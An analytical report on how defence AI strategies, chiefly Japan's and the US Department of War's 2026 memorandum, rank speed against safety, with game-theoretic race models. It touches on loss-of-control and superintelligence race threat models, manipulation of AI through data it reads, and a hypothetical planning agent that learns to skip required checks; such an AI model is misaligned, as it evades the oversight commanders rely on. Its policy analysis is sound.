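# How national defence AI strategies trade off safety against strategic advantage

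## What is a defence AI strategy, and how can it be read for its priorities?

A defence AI strategy is a published government document that sets aims and priorities for artificial intelligence (AI) in the armed forces or in national security. The United States, Britain, France and Japan have each issued at least one, and NATO has one for the whole alliance. The United Nations reports that a growing number of states have adopted such documents.

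Governments usually make two promises in their defence AI strategies. One is strategic advantage, a lasting military or technological edge over rival states, which they mostly expect to get from faster decisions. The other is safety, meaning reliable systems that pass tests and stay under human control. These promises conflict when testing takes months and another country is already fielding a system. A strategy is informative about a government's priorities mainly where the government specifies what it will do in that situation.

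### What armed forces use AI for

Most military AI is not a weapon. A 2025 study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues), sorts the uses by function. Intelligence staff use AI to search satellite images, sensor data and intercepted communications for patterns. Commanders use it to pick out high-value targets and to compare plans within limits that people set, such as how much harm to civilians they will tolerate. It lets drones keep working after an enemy has cut the radio link. Behind the front, it predicts which parts will fail, routes supply convoys and generates opponents for training simulators. Armed forces also use it for recruitment, finance and other office work.

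Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that Japan's Ministry of Defense studied the conflict between the US-Israeli side and Iran and found that the US military had used AI to select targets and means of attack. Because a targeting error can kill people while an error in forecasting spare parts wastes money, a promise to test "AI" means little until the reader knows which of these uses it covers.

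### Why modern AI is hard to test

Engineers can check a conventional fuze or radar against a written specification of what each part should do. Most current AI has no such part-by-part description. Developers adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and the resulting behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Testers therefore have to try the system on sample cases, which may not resemble the war in which soldiers will use it.

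Military data are scarce, and an AI system may respond unpredictably to a situation absent from its training examples. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of an intelligence system whose developers did not account for local customs. In a place where people ordinarily carry arms, it may flag them as threats. A system that meets the required standard in a desert may also fail in snow, so allies who share models may learn little from one another's test results. Other faults can appear only when engineers connect several systems that each worked alone.

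Military buyers traditionally test a prototype, run an operational trial and then treat evaluation as finished. But an AI system's performance can shift with new data, so Persi Paoli and colleagues want evaluation to continue for as long as the system is in use, with repeated legal reviews.

Two terms recur in the strategies covered here. Test and evaluation means checking, before and during use, whether a system performs as intended and where it fails. Assurance is the documented evidence that a system is safe, lawful and reliable enough for a stated use.

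Safety and speed conflict most directly over retesting. A ministry that wants to give soldiers each new version of a model within weeks must also test it within weeks. If the ministry cannot, it has to delay the version, test less of it, or release it using evidence from the previous version.

### Strategies, directives, principles and position papers

Defence AI strategies are soft law. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) use this term for guidelines and processes that shape behaviour without a strict legal mandate, and distinguish it from hard law, meaning formal rules with legal force. The Geneva Conventions and national statutes are hard law.

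A defence AI strategy guides spending and attention, but courts generally don't enforce it and a new minister can replace it. A directive is an order within a ministry that officials and officers must follow until someone with authority changes it or grants an exception. Many ministries also publish ethical principles under the label "responsible AI", which name standards such as lawfulness, reliability and traceability. These principles take effect only when a directive or contract turns them into steps that a particular person must carry out. Governments write diplomatic position papers for other governments, for example in response to the December 2024 UN General Assembly resolution that led to states sharing their views on military AI. Such a paper may commit a country's diplomats to a position, but it doesn't give instructions to military officers.

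Japan has published several of these kinds of document. Its *Defense AI Vision* of November 2026 is a strategy that includes a set of principles. The ministry's guideline for research and development, which Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) summarises in English, is much closer to a rule. Reviewers first classify each AI-equipped system as high or low risk, then examine whether the project is appropriate on legal and policy grounds, and finally how its managers handle the technical risks.

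The ministry's website also carries the Defense Science and Technology Board's *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026), a report on AI for command support and drones. It opens with a notice that it does not represent the ministry's official view or policy, so quoting it as Japanese policy would be an easy mistake.

### Five questions for reading a strategy

The same five questions can be applied to every text, whatever its kind.

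1. **Which aim ranks first?** The order of items in a list is weak evidence. Deadlines, budgets and measures of success are better, and best of all is a sentence on which aim gives way.
2. **Is testing a condition of use, a help to adoption, or an obstacle?** It is a condition if a system that has not passed stays out of service. Some authors instead value testing because troops will use what they trust, and others list it among the delays they mean to cut.
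3. **Who may waive the tests?** A strict requirement that a programme manager can set aside alone may protect less than a mild one that only a minister can lift.
4. **Which risks of losing control does the government name?** Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Over-trusting operators, enemy hackers and deliberate misuse are neighbouring problems, and a government can treat all of them at length without touching this one.
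5. **What does it write about rivals and agreements?** A named rival tends to serve as a reason for haste. Offers to share information or accept limits mark where an agreement might start, if they are sincere.

### A worked example: Japan in 2024 and 2026

Japan's defence ministry adopted its first AI policy in July 2024 and revised it with the *Defense AI Vision* on 27 November 2026. The ministry wrote in 2024 that "human involvement must be ensured" and in 2026 that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". A Kyodo News report in The Straits Times, *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), quotes both phrases and treats the second as stronger.

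That is only half right. The older phrase requires a person to take part, while the newer one assigns responsibility for the outcome, and a commander can be responsible for a decision in which he took very little part. The fullest account of the *Vision*, 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026), supports this reading. The ministry wants to move away from having people merely confirm what an AI system produces, and instead have them define its purpose and authority, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and step in when necessary. This gives people more to do before the system runs and probably less to do at each output.

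Minoru Kihara, the minister in 2024, presented the earlier policy largely as an answer to a shrinking and ageing population, according to The Decoder's *Japan's defense ministry releases first AI policy to tackle shrinking population*. People were to identify a problem and then apply AI to it, an approach the columnist 小島 (2026) calls somewhat restrained in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか 新指針ににじむ人口減少と予算への危機感*. In 2026 the ministry wants to change how Japan's defence power works as a whole. Its five principles put human judgment first, followed by law, safety and reliability, independent access to technology and data, and rapid introduction. But the ministry will judge success by three "transitions", and the first of those is turning information quickly into decisions and action, with human command second. Because the two lists rank speed so differently, one can fairly conclude at most that the ministry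 puts human responsibility above speed and leaves open whether testing outranks speed too.

The ministry says an AI system's performance can change after it enters service, so it calls for tests before introduction, monitoring in use, periodic reassessment, checks at each update and, where needed, a return to the previous version. This appears to make testing a condition of use, though 日本時事新聞 reports no pass mark and no official with the power to refuse a system.

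The same detailed account mentions no waivers, or permissions to skip a test. This is weak evidence that none exist, because waivers normally belong in lower-level rules and the ministry has also left budgets and timetables to a later plan.

**Loss of control.** The dangers the ministry names are operators who trust the machine too much, tampering with data, manipulation of an AI system through the information it reads, and lost communications. The ministry also expects "AI agents" to carry out chains of tasks across connected systems under delegated authority. If a system goes wrong, its safeguards are to have a human intervene and to restore an earlier version, but both work only if the system can still be stopped.

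**Rivals and agreements.** The ministry restates that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, and it promises to help shape international norms. The pressure for speed comes partly from Japan's ally, the United States. According to the analysis that Jiji Press reported in September 2026, Japan must not fall behind US forces in decision-making. An arms control agreement with China would not remove that pressure.

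### Earlier comparisons

The widest survey so far is *The Very Long Game* (2024), a book of case studies on 25 countries from the Defense AI Observatory, a research group in Hamburg. Each chapter has the same six headings, covering how the armed forces think about AI, develop it, organise for it, pay for it, field it and train people to use it. Heiko Borchert, who wrote the introduction, finds that all 25 countries work within one approach, in which people stay in charge and the systems depend on large amounts of data. He could not compare spending properly because countries have no common way of counting it. The chapters describe late 2023 and early 2024, before either of the Japanese texts above. They focus on adoption and have no heading for testing, so they cover how fast each country is moving in more detail than what it would give up to move faster.

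UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) advises governments on what to write in their strategies. When it came out, only a handful of national AI strategies had a section on security and defence, and even fewer were devoted to it. Yasmin Afina, who drafted the guidelines, recommends measurable objectives, a body to oversee progress, and audits or outside reviews of whether the state is carrying out its strategy. She also recommends that governments keep test data separate from training data and be careful about giving developers access to it, because a developer who can see the test can tune a system to pass it and still leave it unreliable in the field.

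The guidelines warn that a perceived "AI arms race" may lead a state to speed up procurement, and they advise it to weigh the effect on legal compliance and ethics. None of their headings covers which should take priority when these conflict. A government could follow the guidelines closely and still publish a strategy that does not rank speed against safety.

Two newer surveys cover some of the same ground. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (UNIDIR, 2026) gathers existing national policies and views from regional consultations. *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, written for UNIDIR by Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), compares the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India. It is a preliminary study by student fellows, and it mixes policy texts with news about weapons and contracts. It does discuss testing in its section on France, where it warns of a risk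 of over-reliance on AI advice if standards for testing and oversight stay vague.

### What published texts cannot settle

Secrecy is the largest obstacle to reading a strategy for its priorities. UNIDIR suggests that states consider publishing one version of their strategy and keeping a fuller one classified. The classified version would probably contain waiver powers, test thresholds and the uses a government has privately ruled out. What a government publishes is therefore better evidence of its priorities than what it leaves out.

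Translation is a smaller but constant problem. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), the English record of the research guideline's announcement, is labelled a provisional translation by an outside company, for reference only. The contrast between "must be ensured" and "bear" in the example above comes from a news agency's English wording, so the verbs alone are weak evidence.

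Governments also write these strategies for several audiences. UNIDIR lists winning resources, informing the public and reassuring other states among a strategy's purposes. A ministry has reason to sound ambitious to those who control its budget and careful to foreign diplomats, so it may overstate its ambition or its caution.

Military practice can also differ from published strategy. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link between operators and their drones, which gives both armies a reason to let the drones operate autonomously. Some heavy users of military AI also publish very little about it. Israel, for example, has issued few strategic texts, so a comparison of documents captures little of what it does. Comparing documents therefore makes it easiest to criticise governments that write candidly about their priorities, and gives almost no basis for criticising a government that stays silent.

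## When does competition lead states to accept less safety?

A government can value safety and still test its AI systems less because it expects a rival to do the same. Political scientists and economists modelled this pressure long before modern AI. In their models, its strength depends mostly on how close the rivals are and how bad losing is compared with causing a disaster.

### The security dilemma

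*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. Germany therefore had a reason to build warships even if Britain had no plan to attack. There is no world government to enforce a promise of restraint, so each side prepares for the other to break it.

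The dilemma is most severe for a state that would suffer badly if it held back alone. Jervis cites the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe. They disagreed mainly about how badly the United States would suffer if it came second, and people who argue about military AI today often disagree about the same thing.

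Waiting for clear evidence of what a rival is building is more dangerous when attacking is easier than defending, because wars are then short and a country may lose before its factories can supply its army. But governments act on what they believe about this balance, and they can be wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a quick victory for whoever attacked first, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Defence ministries that now expect AI to make wars much faster may be right, but they could be making a similar mistake.

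Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, and it recommends that Britain build. It doesn't consider the case in which neither country built. A defence AI strategy that compares only leading with falling behind likewise leaves out the case in which both sides hold back.

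Jervis wrote about the number and kinds of weapons states acquire. Testing becomes part of the security dilemma when it delays deployment or reduces performance, because a state can then gain an advantage over its rival by testing less.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but note that the model also covers other technology races. The description below uses two states as the competitors.

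1. Each state has a fixed capability, which stands for its skill at building the technology.
2. Each state chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A state's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. Every unit of safety therefore costs a unit of speed.
4. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits both states.
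5. A state's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if the rival's system works. The number e measures hostility. At e = 0 a state does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both states know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader chooses a safety level s. The follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good when

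s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the safest level the leader can choose without inviting the follower to overtake is the smaller of 1 and d/e. For a lead of 0.2 this gives:

| Hostility (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it gains nothing from overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

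Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but justify it in one sentence instead of the steps above. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model. They also find that the follower's safety level is (1 − e) times the leader's. In the middle row that is 0.2, just low enough for the follower to match the leader's score and stop the leader from adding any precautions.

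In this model, a state whose lead exceeds its hostility can take every precaution and still win, so strategic advantage and safety do not always conflict. In practice, though, a government benefits only if it recognises that its lead is large enough and uses it for testing.

More competitors raise the chance of disaster when everyone's capabilities are known. If hostility is 1 and each state's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two states and 83% with five.

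### What later models change

In the original model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and find that states take fewer risks when a small gain in performance hardly changes the odds of winning. They see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. While nobody knew how much uranium a bomb needed, physicists in several countries openly published their results on fission. Once American officials could forecast how long the work would take, spending and secrecy grew. The United States carried out the first test in 1945 although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

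Armstrong and colleagues found that states can take more risk when they know more about their own and each other's AI capabilities. By their formulas, two states with hostility 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 face no risk of disaster if neither knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both capabilities, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that making capabilities known becomes safer than keeping them secret when luck matters enough, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

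In the researchers' historical cases, the United States sped up both when the Soviet Union proved it had a lead and when it only claimed one. The Soviet Union publicly proved a narrow lead with the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and the United States sped up its own delayed programme. Soviet leaders also boasted about their long-range missiles without proving anything, and the Americans, who believed they were behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the researchers picked them to show its effects.

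States in the Armstrong model choose once, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm's technology runs ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ruins both firms. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, slowing down is a stable outcome and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds.

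This seems to contradict the finding that knowledge is harmful, but the results differ because they make different assumptions about whether rivals can respond to each other. The newer assumption, that they can, probably fits defence ministries better because they revise their plans constantly. However, Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking companies, and suggest only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

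*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can hold a technology back until they understand its risks. A moderately hostile follower does so unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a wide gap becomes more dangerous than a narrow one when hostility is high. The formula d/e implies the opposite, so whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on the model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) highlights another result from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that safety work can increase risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner. For instance, a ministry that makes a targeting system more reliable may respond by supervising it less.

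**The price of disaster.** Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Losing control of it can cost a state more than winning would gain. They find four possible outcomes:

- Both states pause.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
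- Each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause.
- The leader pauses and the follower races.

In the Armstrong model, a worse disaster has the same effect as lower hostility, because e is the loss from a rival's victory as a share of the loss from a disaster. If the winner takes everything and a disaster is four times as bad as winning is good, e is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which is the safe row of the table. Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of losing control is making a pause more realistic. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The 15% risk of catastrophe they assign to racing is their own estimate from expert surveys.

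The models above assume that a disaster hurts both sides. That fits an accidental nuclear war or a loss of control over a very powerful AI, but it fits poorly when a targeting system mistakes its own side's vehicles for the enemy's, since the rival then benefits. Suppose that in the Armstrong model a failure instead gives victory to the other side. The follower now expects 1 − e + e(s − d) if it overtakes and 1 − es if it stays behind, so it stays behind as long as the leader's safety, s, is at most (1 + d)/2. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6, whatever the level of hostility. That is three times the 0.2 in the table for bitter rivals, but lower than before for nearly friendly ones, because a failure now does them little harm. The original model therefore probably exaggerates how much competition between enemies reduces the testing of ordinary military systems.

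### When is delay worse than failure?

Officials who favour speed often argue that delay is riskier than imperfection, and an American policy sentence on imperfect alignment takes this form. Whether they are right depends on three quantities. A ministry should skip a test only if

cost of delay > fall in the probability of failure × cost of failure.

The fall in probability is the chance of failure without the test minus the chance after engineers have run the test and fixed the problems it revealed. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. They assume that the test lowers the chance of a serious failure from 12% to 2% in every case.

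| System | Cost of delay | Cost of failure | Expected loss the test prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tool that summarises documents | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | Skip the test |
| Weapon in peacetime | 2 | 500 | 50 | Test |
| Same weapon in a war that is going badly | 80 | 500 | 50 | Skip the test |

The test works equally well on the office tool and the peacetime weapon, but the slogan is correct only for the office tool. It becomes correct for the weapon only when waiting costs more than 50 million. Competition matters because a rival's progress raises the cost of waiting without reducing the cost of a failure.

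Real decisions are harder, partly because a ministry has to estimate how much a test will help before running it. Copies of the same software also share the same faults, so the harm from a failure grows with the number of copies in use. Civilian deaths count only if officials include them in the calculation. But a ministry rarely has to choose between full testing and none. It can limit the harm from failure while testing continues by giving a new system to one military unit, or by allowing it only for tasks in which a mistake does little damage.

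Officials who treat the loss from coming second as unlimited cannot justify waiting for any test. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that actors in the race to general AI who see this loss as infinite rationally strip away safeguards. Similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Whether delay is the greater risk depends on the system, so a government that declares it the greater risk for all its systems has not compared the risks.

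### The case for speed

In wartime, the alternative to an imperfect system is often no system. An army whose drones crash whenever the enemy jams them loses equipment, and probably soldiers, every week. A navigation program that works on two flights out of three would help immediately, while one that works every time may arrive after the front has collapsed. Peacetime test rules leave out the losses caused by waiting, because nobody blames the test office for them.

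*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over most AI research. They think the leading country's systems would then improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead would keep growing. They expect the leader to go on to develop weapons that could easily disarm its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays are a main source for this view, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. If he is right, a country that delays could give up an enormous strategic advantage.

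But as Amadori and colleagues point out, the doctrine rests on the belief that the winner can control the system it has built. If the winner loses control, its lead gives it no advantage. Supporters of the doctrine therefore have a strong reason to hurry most of the work, but little reason to rush or skip tests of whether people can still stop the system.

### The case that safety is itself an advantage

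Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* against the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win. He quotes supporters of this idea, including Vice President JD Vance, who warned in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In Abiri's view, their position depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow development, and that moving faster without them makes the country safer.

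He is most convincing on the first. He cites a 2025 index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that shrinks this quickly is a poor reason to accept a lasting loss of safety, unless Aschenbrenner is right that a few months can be decisive. Scores on general tests are also weak evidence of which army can use AI better in the field.

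Abiri's second point applies less directly to armed forces, because much of the research on whether rules help or hinder innovation concerns environmental regulation. A carmaker may gain customers from stricter standards, but a brigade gets no such benefit from waiting three months for a certificate.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that unreliable military AI leads commanders into mistakes and gives enemies weaknesses to exploit, so lower safety thresholds may themselves put the United States at a disadvantage against China. They also dispute the claim that rivalry leaves no time for standards, since American engineers developed formal risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.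 But the same rivalry also produced many risky practices with the weapons themselves, so this history shows that strict standards are possible during a race, not that a race encourages them.

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that an AI system should not be accepted just because it performs as well as the average person, since AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This weakens the wartime argument for speed, which compares AI with what soldiers have now, but doesn't refute it, because a commander under attack still has to choose from the options available.

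A war could lead armed forces to accept less safety or to insist on more. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think that smaller wars may encourage hasty deployment, but only if safety measures greatly reduce performance and that loss outweighs armed forces' preference for predictable equipment. They call this path plausible but highly conditional.

The argument that safety is an advantage is strongest when a failure harms the user, as when a drone is jammed or a command system is hacked. An army has its own reasons to prevent such failures, whatever its rivals do. The argument is weaker when a failure harms others, as when a system misidentifies civilians, or when damage from a loss of control spreads across borders. Self-interest alone is likely to produce too little testing for these risks, so a rule or an agreement between states would add most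 here, provided that each side could check the other's compliance.

### Is "arms race" the right term?

The term "arms race" fits only part of the competition over AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They accept, however, that this competition could include an arms race in military applications. Khlaaf and Myers West are more sceptical, and stress that AI is a way to support decisions or automate tasks, not itself a weapon.

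Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of competition that are both called "arms races". In the first, states accumulate weapons they already know how to build, and the main danger is war. In the second, states compete to be first to develop a new technology, and the development itself can cause a disaster. The models in this section describe the second kind, which is better called a "technology race". "Arms race" suits cases where rivals field particular weapons, such as autonomous drones, in response to each other, but not software for recruitment or finance, even when a defence ministry buys it.

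Calling AI competition an "arms race" matters because believing in a race can be enough to start one. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support it had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. A ministry that describes all its AI as part of an arms race treats delays to its office software as if they were as harmful as delays to its drones.

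## How does the United States rank speed against safety?

From 2018 to 2023, the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) promised both fast adoption and safe systems without stating which took priority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ranked speed first in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. President Donald Trump asked for reliable and controllable AI in a memorandum that June, but did not withdraw Hegseth's ranking.

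### From 2018 to 2023

The Department of Defense wrote in the public summary of its 2018 AI strategy that "we must lead in responsibly developing and using these powerful technologies". Military ethics and AI safety were one of the strategy's five lines of work. Officials wanted the United States to lead in both safety and weapons, so they had little reason to rank one below the other.

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" meant that each system would have a defined use and that engineers would test it for that use throughout its life. "Governable" meant that people could switch off a system that behaved in ways they had not intended. In June 2022 the department published a responsible AI pathway that turned the principles into tasks for particular offices.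 The pathway's stated goal was trust, so the department treated testing mainly as a way to help adoption.

The emphasis was already moving towards speed under President Joe Biden. The Department of Defense's 2023 *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* is subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage", and the department's announcement, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*, gives the strategy's purpose as decision superiority on the battlefield. At the launch, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, spoke of integrating AI "responsibly and at speed", according to Shephard Media's *US DoD updates approach to the threats and benefits of AI*. That phrase could justify either finishing a system's tests or fielding it sooner.

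### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's six-page *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) went to the department's senior leaders, commanders and agency directors. It is as much a directive as a strategy, because Hegseth repeatedly writes "I direct" and names the office that must act.

Hegseth calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". He also writes of an "AI arms race", though part of what he orders is office software. The unclassified text refers only to "our adversaries" and "the enemy", without naming China or Russia. Hegseth considers the United States already ahead of its adversaries and wants to use that lead to go faster. A lead could instead allow time for testing, as in the Armstrong model.

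Hegseth starts with seven "pace-setting projects" and sets the same pace for all of them, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do. One, GenAI.mil, gives commercial chatbots to the department's three million staff and troops. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). A third is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

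The deadlines are better evidence of his priorities than the slogans. The deadlines run from the date of the memorandum unless the table gives another starting point.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 7 days from a refusal | An office that denies the department's AI office data must justify itself |
| 30 days | Services, commands and agencies each choose at least three more projects to speed up, and components hand over catalogues of their data |
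| 30 days from a model's public release | The newest commercial models reach military users |
| 60 days | Components submit plans for hiring AI staff |
| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| 180 days | Officials add an "any lawful use" clause to AI contracts |
| 6 months | Users give a first demonstration of the seven projects |

None of these is a deadline for testing whether a system is reliable. The closest is the objectivity benchmark, which concerns whether a model gives truthful answers free of "ideological 'tuning'".

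Hegseth makes delivery within 30 days "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. Security approval, installation and any military testing must all fit within that time. WashingtonExec (2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, calls this "an extraordinary pace" for a department that spent years building frameworks to test systems throughout their lives. The rule also gives a company that would like three months of trials with military users a commercial reason not to ask for them.

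The department could soften the rule by giving a new model to office staff in the first month and to targeting staff later. Hegseth doesn't provide for this and asks for rapid updates "across all echelons".

**Measures of success.** The AI office must report "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time for the seven projects every month, and rank the wider group of projects by speed and impact. It must also measure how much people use each system and its effect on missions, and Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on those two measures. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair about performance, because "mission impact" is a kind of performance, but it is right about reliability, because none of the required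 measures counts errors.

Usage figures can be especially misleading. GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. That is a great success by Hegseth's measure, but it doesn't show how often the answers are wrong.

### Testing as a "blocker"

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth lists data sharing, authorisations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. An authorisation to operate is an official's signed acceptance of the security risk of running a piece of software on a military network.

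He does not make quite clear what he wants to remove. "Blockers to" these activities could mean whatever slows the testers down, in which case he may simply want faster tests, with more staff and better equipment. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" implies that testing is itself one of those policies. He was no clearer in a speech at SpaceX that month. According to Lopez, in *War Department ‘SWAT Team’ Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers to "test and evaluation" and the rest "operational risks" and added that "we are blowing up these barriers".

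His remedy, a monthly Barrier Removal Board, is better evidence of what he meant. The board may "waive non-statutory requirements," which lets a project skip a test rather than complete it faster, and may pass other obstacles up for immediate decision.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board that grants the waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the department's AI office has also reported to him since August 2025, a move intended to drive adoption. He is therefore responsible both for spreading AI quickly and for deciding which rules may hold it up. Because waivers are decided at a senior level, a junior project manager can't waive a test alone, which is some protection, but nobody on the safety side has a stated right to object.

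The board cannot waive acts of Congress or treaties. In its AI strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) gives examples of statutory duties it will continue to meet, which cover information technology investment, privacy, information security, access for disabled users, record-keeping and the ability of systems to work together. These examples do not include a duty to measure how often a model misidentifies a vehicle, but the list is not complete, and Congress has added duties specific to AI.

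Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence law for fiscal year 2026. Many speed up adoption, while others require the department to write standards and frameworks for governing its AI. One provision creates a steering committee of senior officials to form policy on evaluation and other matters. The board cannot cancel the legal duty to write a governance framework, but it might be able to waive a test that appears only in the finished framework, because that test would be the department's own rule.

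Tillipman's sharpest objection is that Hegseth doesn't require substitute precautions, such as a smaller trial or closer supervision, while a test remains undone. Trump's June memorandum shows that such limits are easy to write. It lets agencies keep certain suppliers they would otherwise have to drop, but each exception lasts at most a year and must come with "appropriate risk mitigation measures", and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Hegseth sets no time limit on the board's waivers and doesn't require anyone to publish them or record the reasons for them, so outsiders have no regular way to learn how often the board waives a test.

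The department's AI office has also become harder to track from outside. In autumn 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. The office's website now lists two officials and no other positions (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

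### What does "imperfect alignment" mean?

Hegseth ranks speed against safety most clearly under "Speed Wins", where he tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He does not define alignment.

In AI research, alignment means how far a system pursues the aims that its developers and users intend. If Hegseth means this, he is accepting systems that sometimes pursue the wrong aim. For example, a planning agent told to shorten the time between finding and striking targets might learn to skip time-consuming checks. The Decoder and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, both read his sentence this way. CNAS (2026) calls the urgency of the January strategy appropriate, but expects AI alignment to become more important even for a government willing to take such risks.

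In Pentagon language, however, "alignment" often means agreement among offices. A plan is aligned when the lawyers, budget staff, testers and services have all accepted it. In that sense, "imperfect alignment" would mean going ahead before all of them agree.

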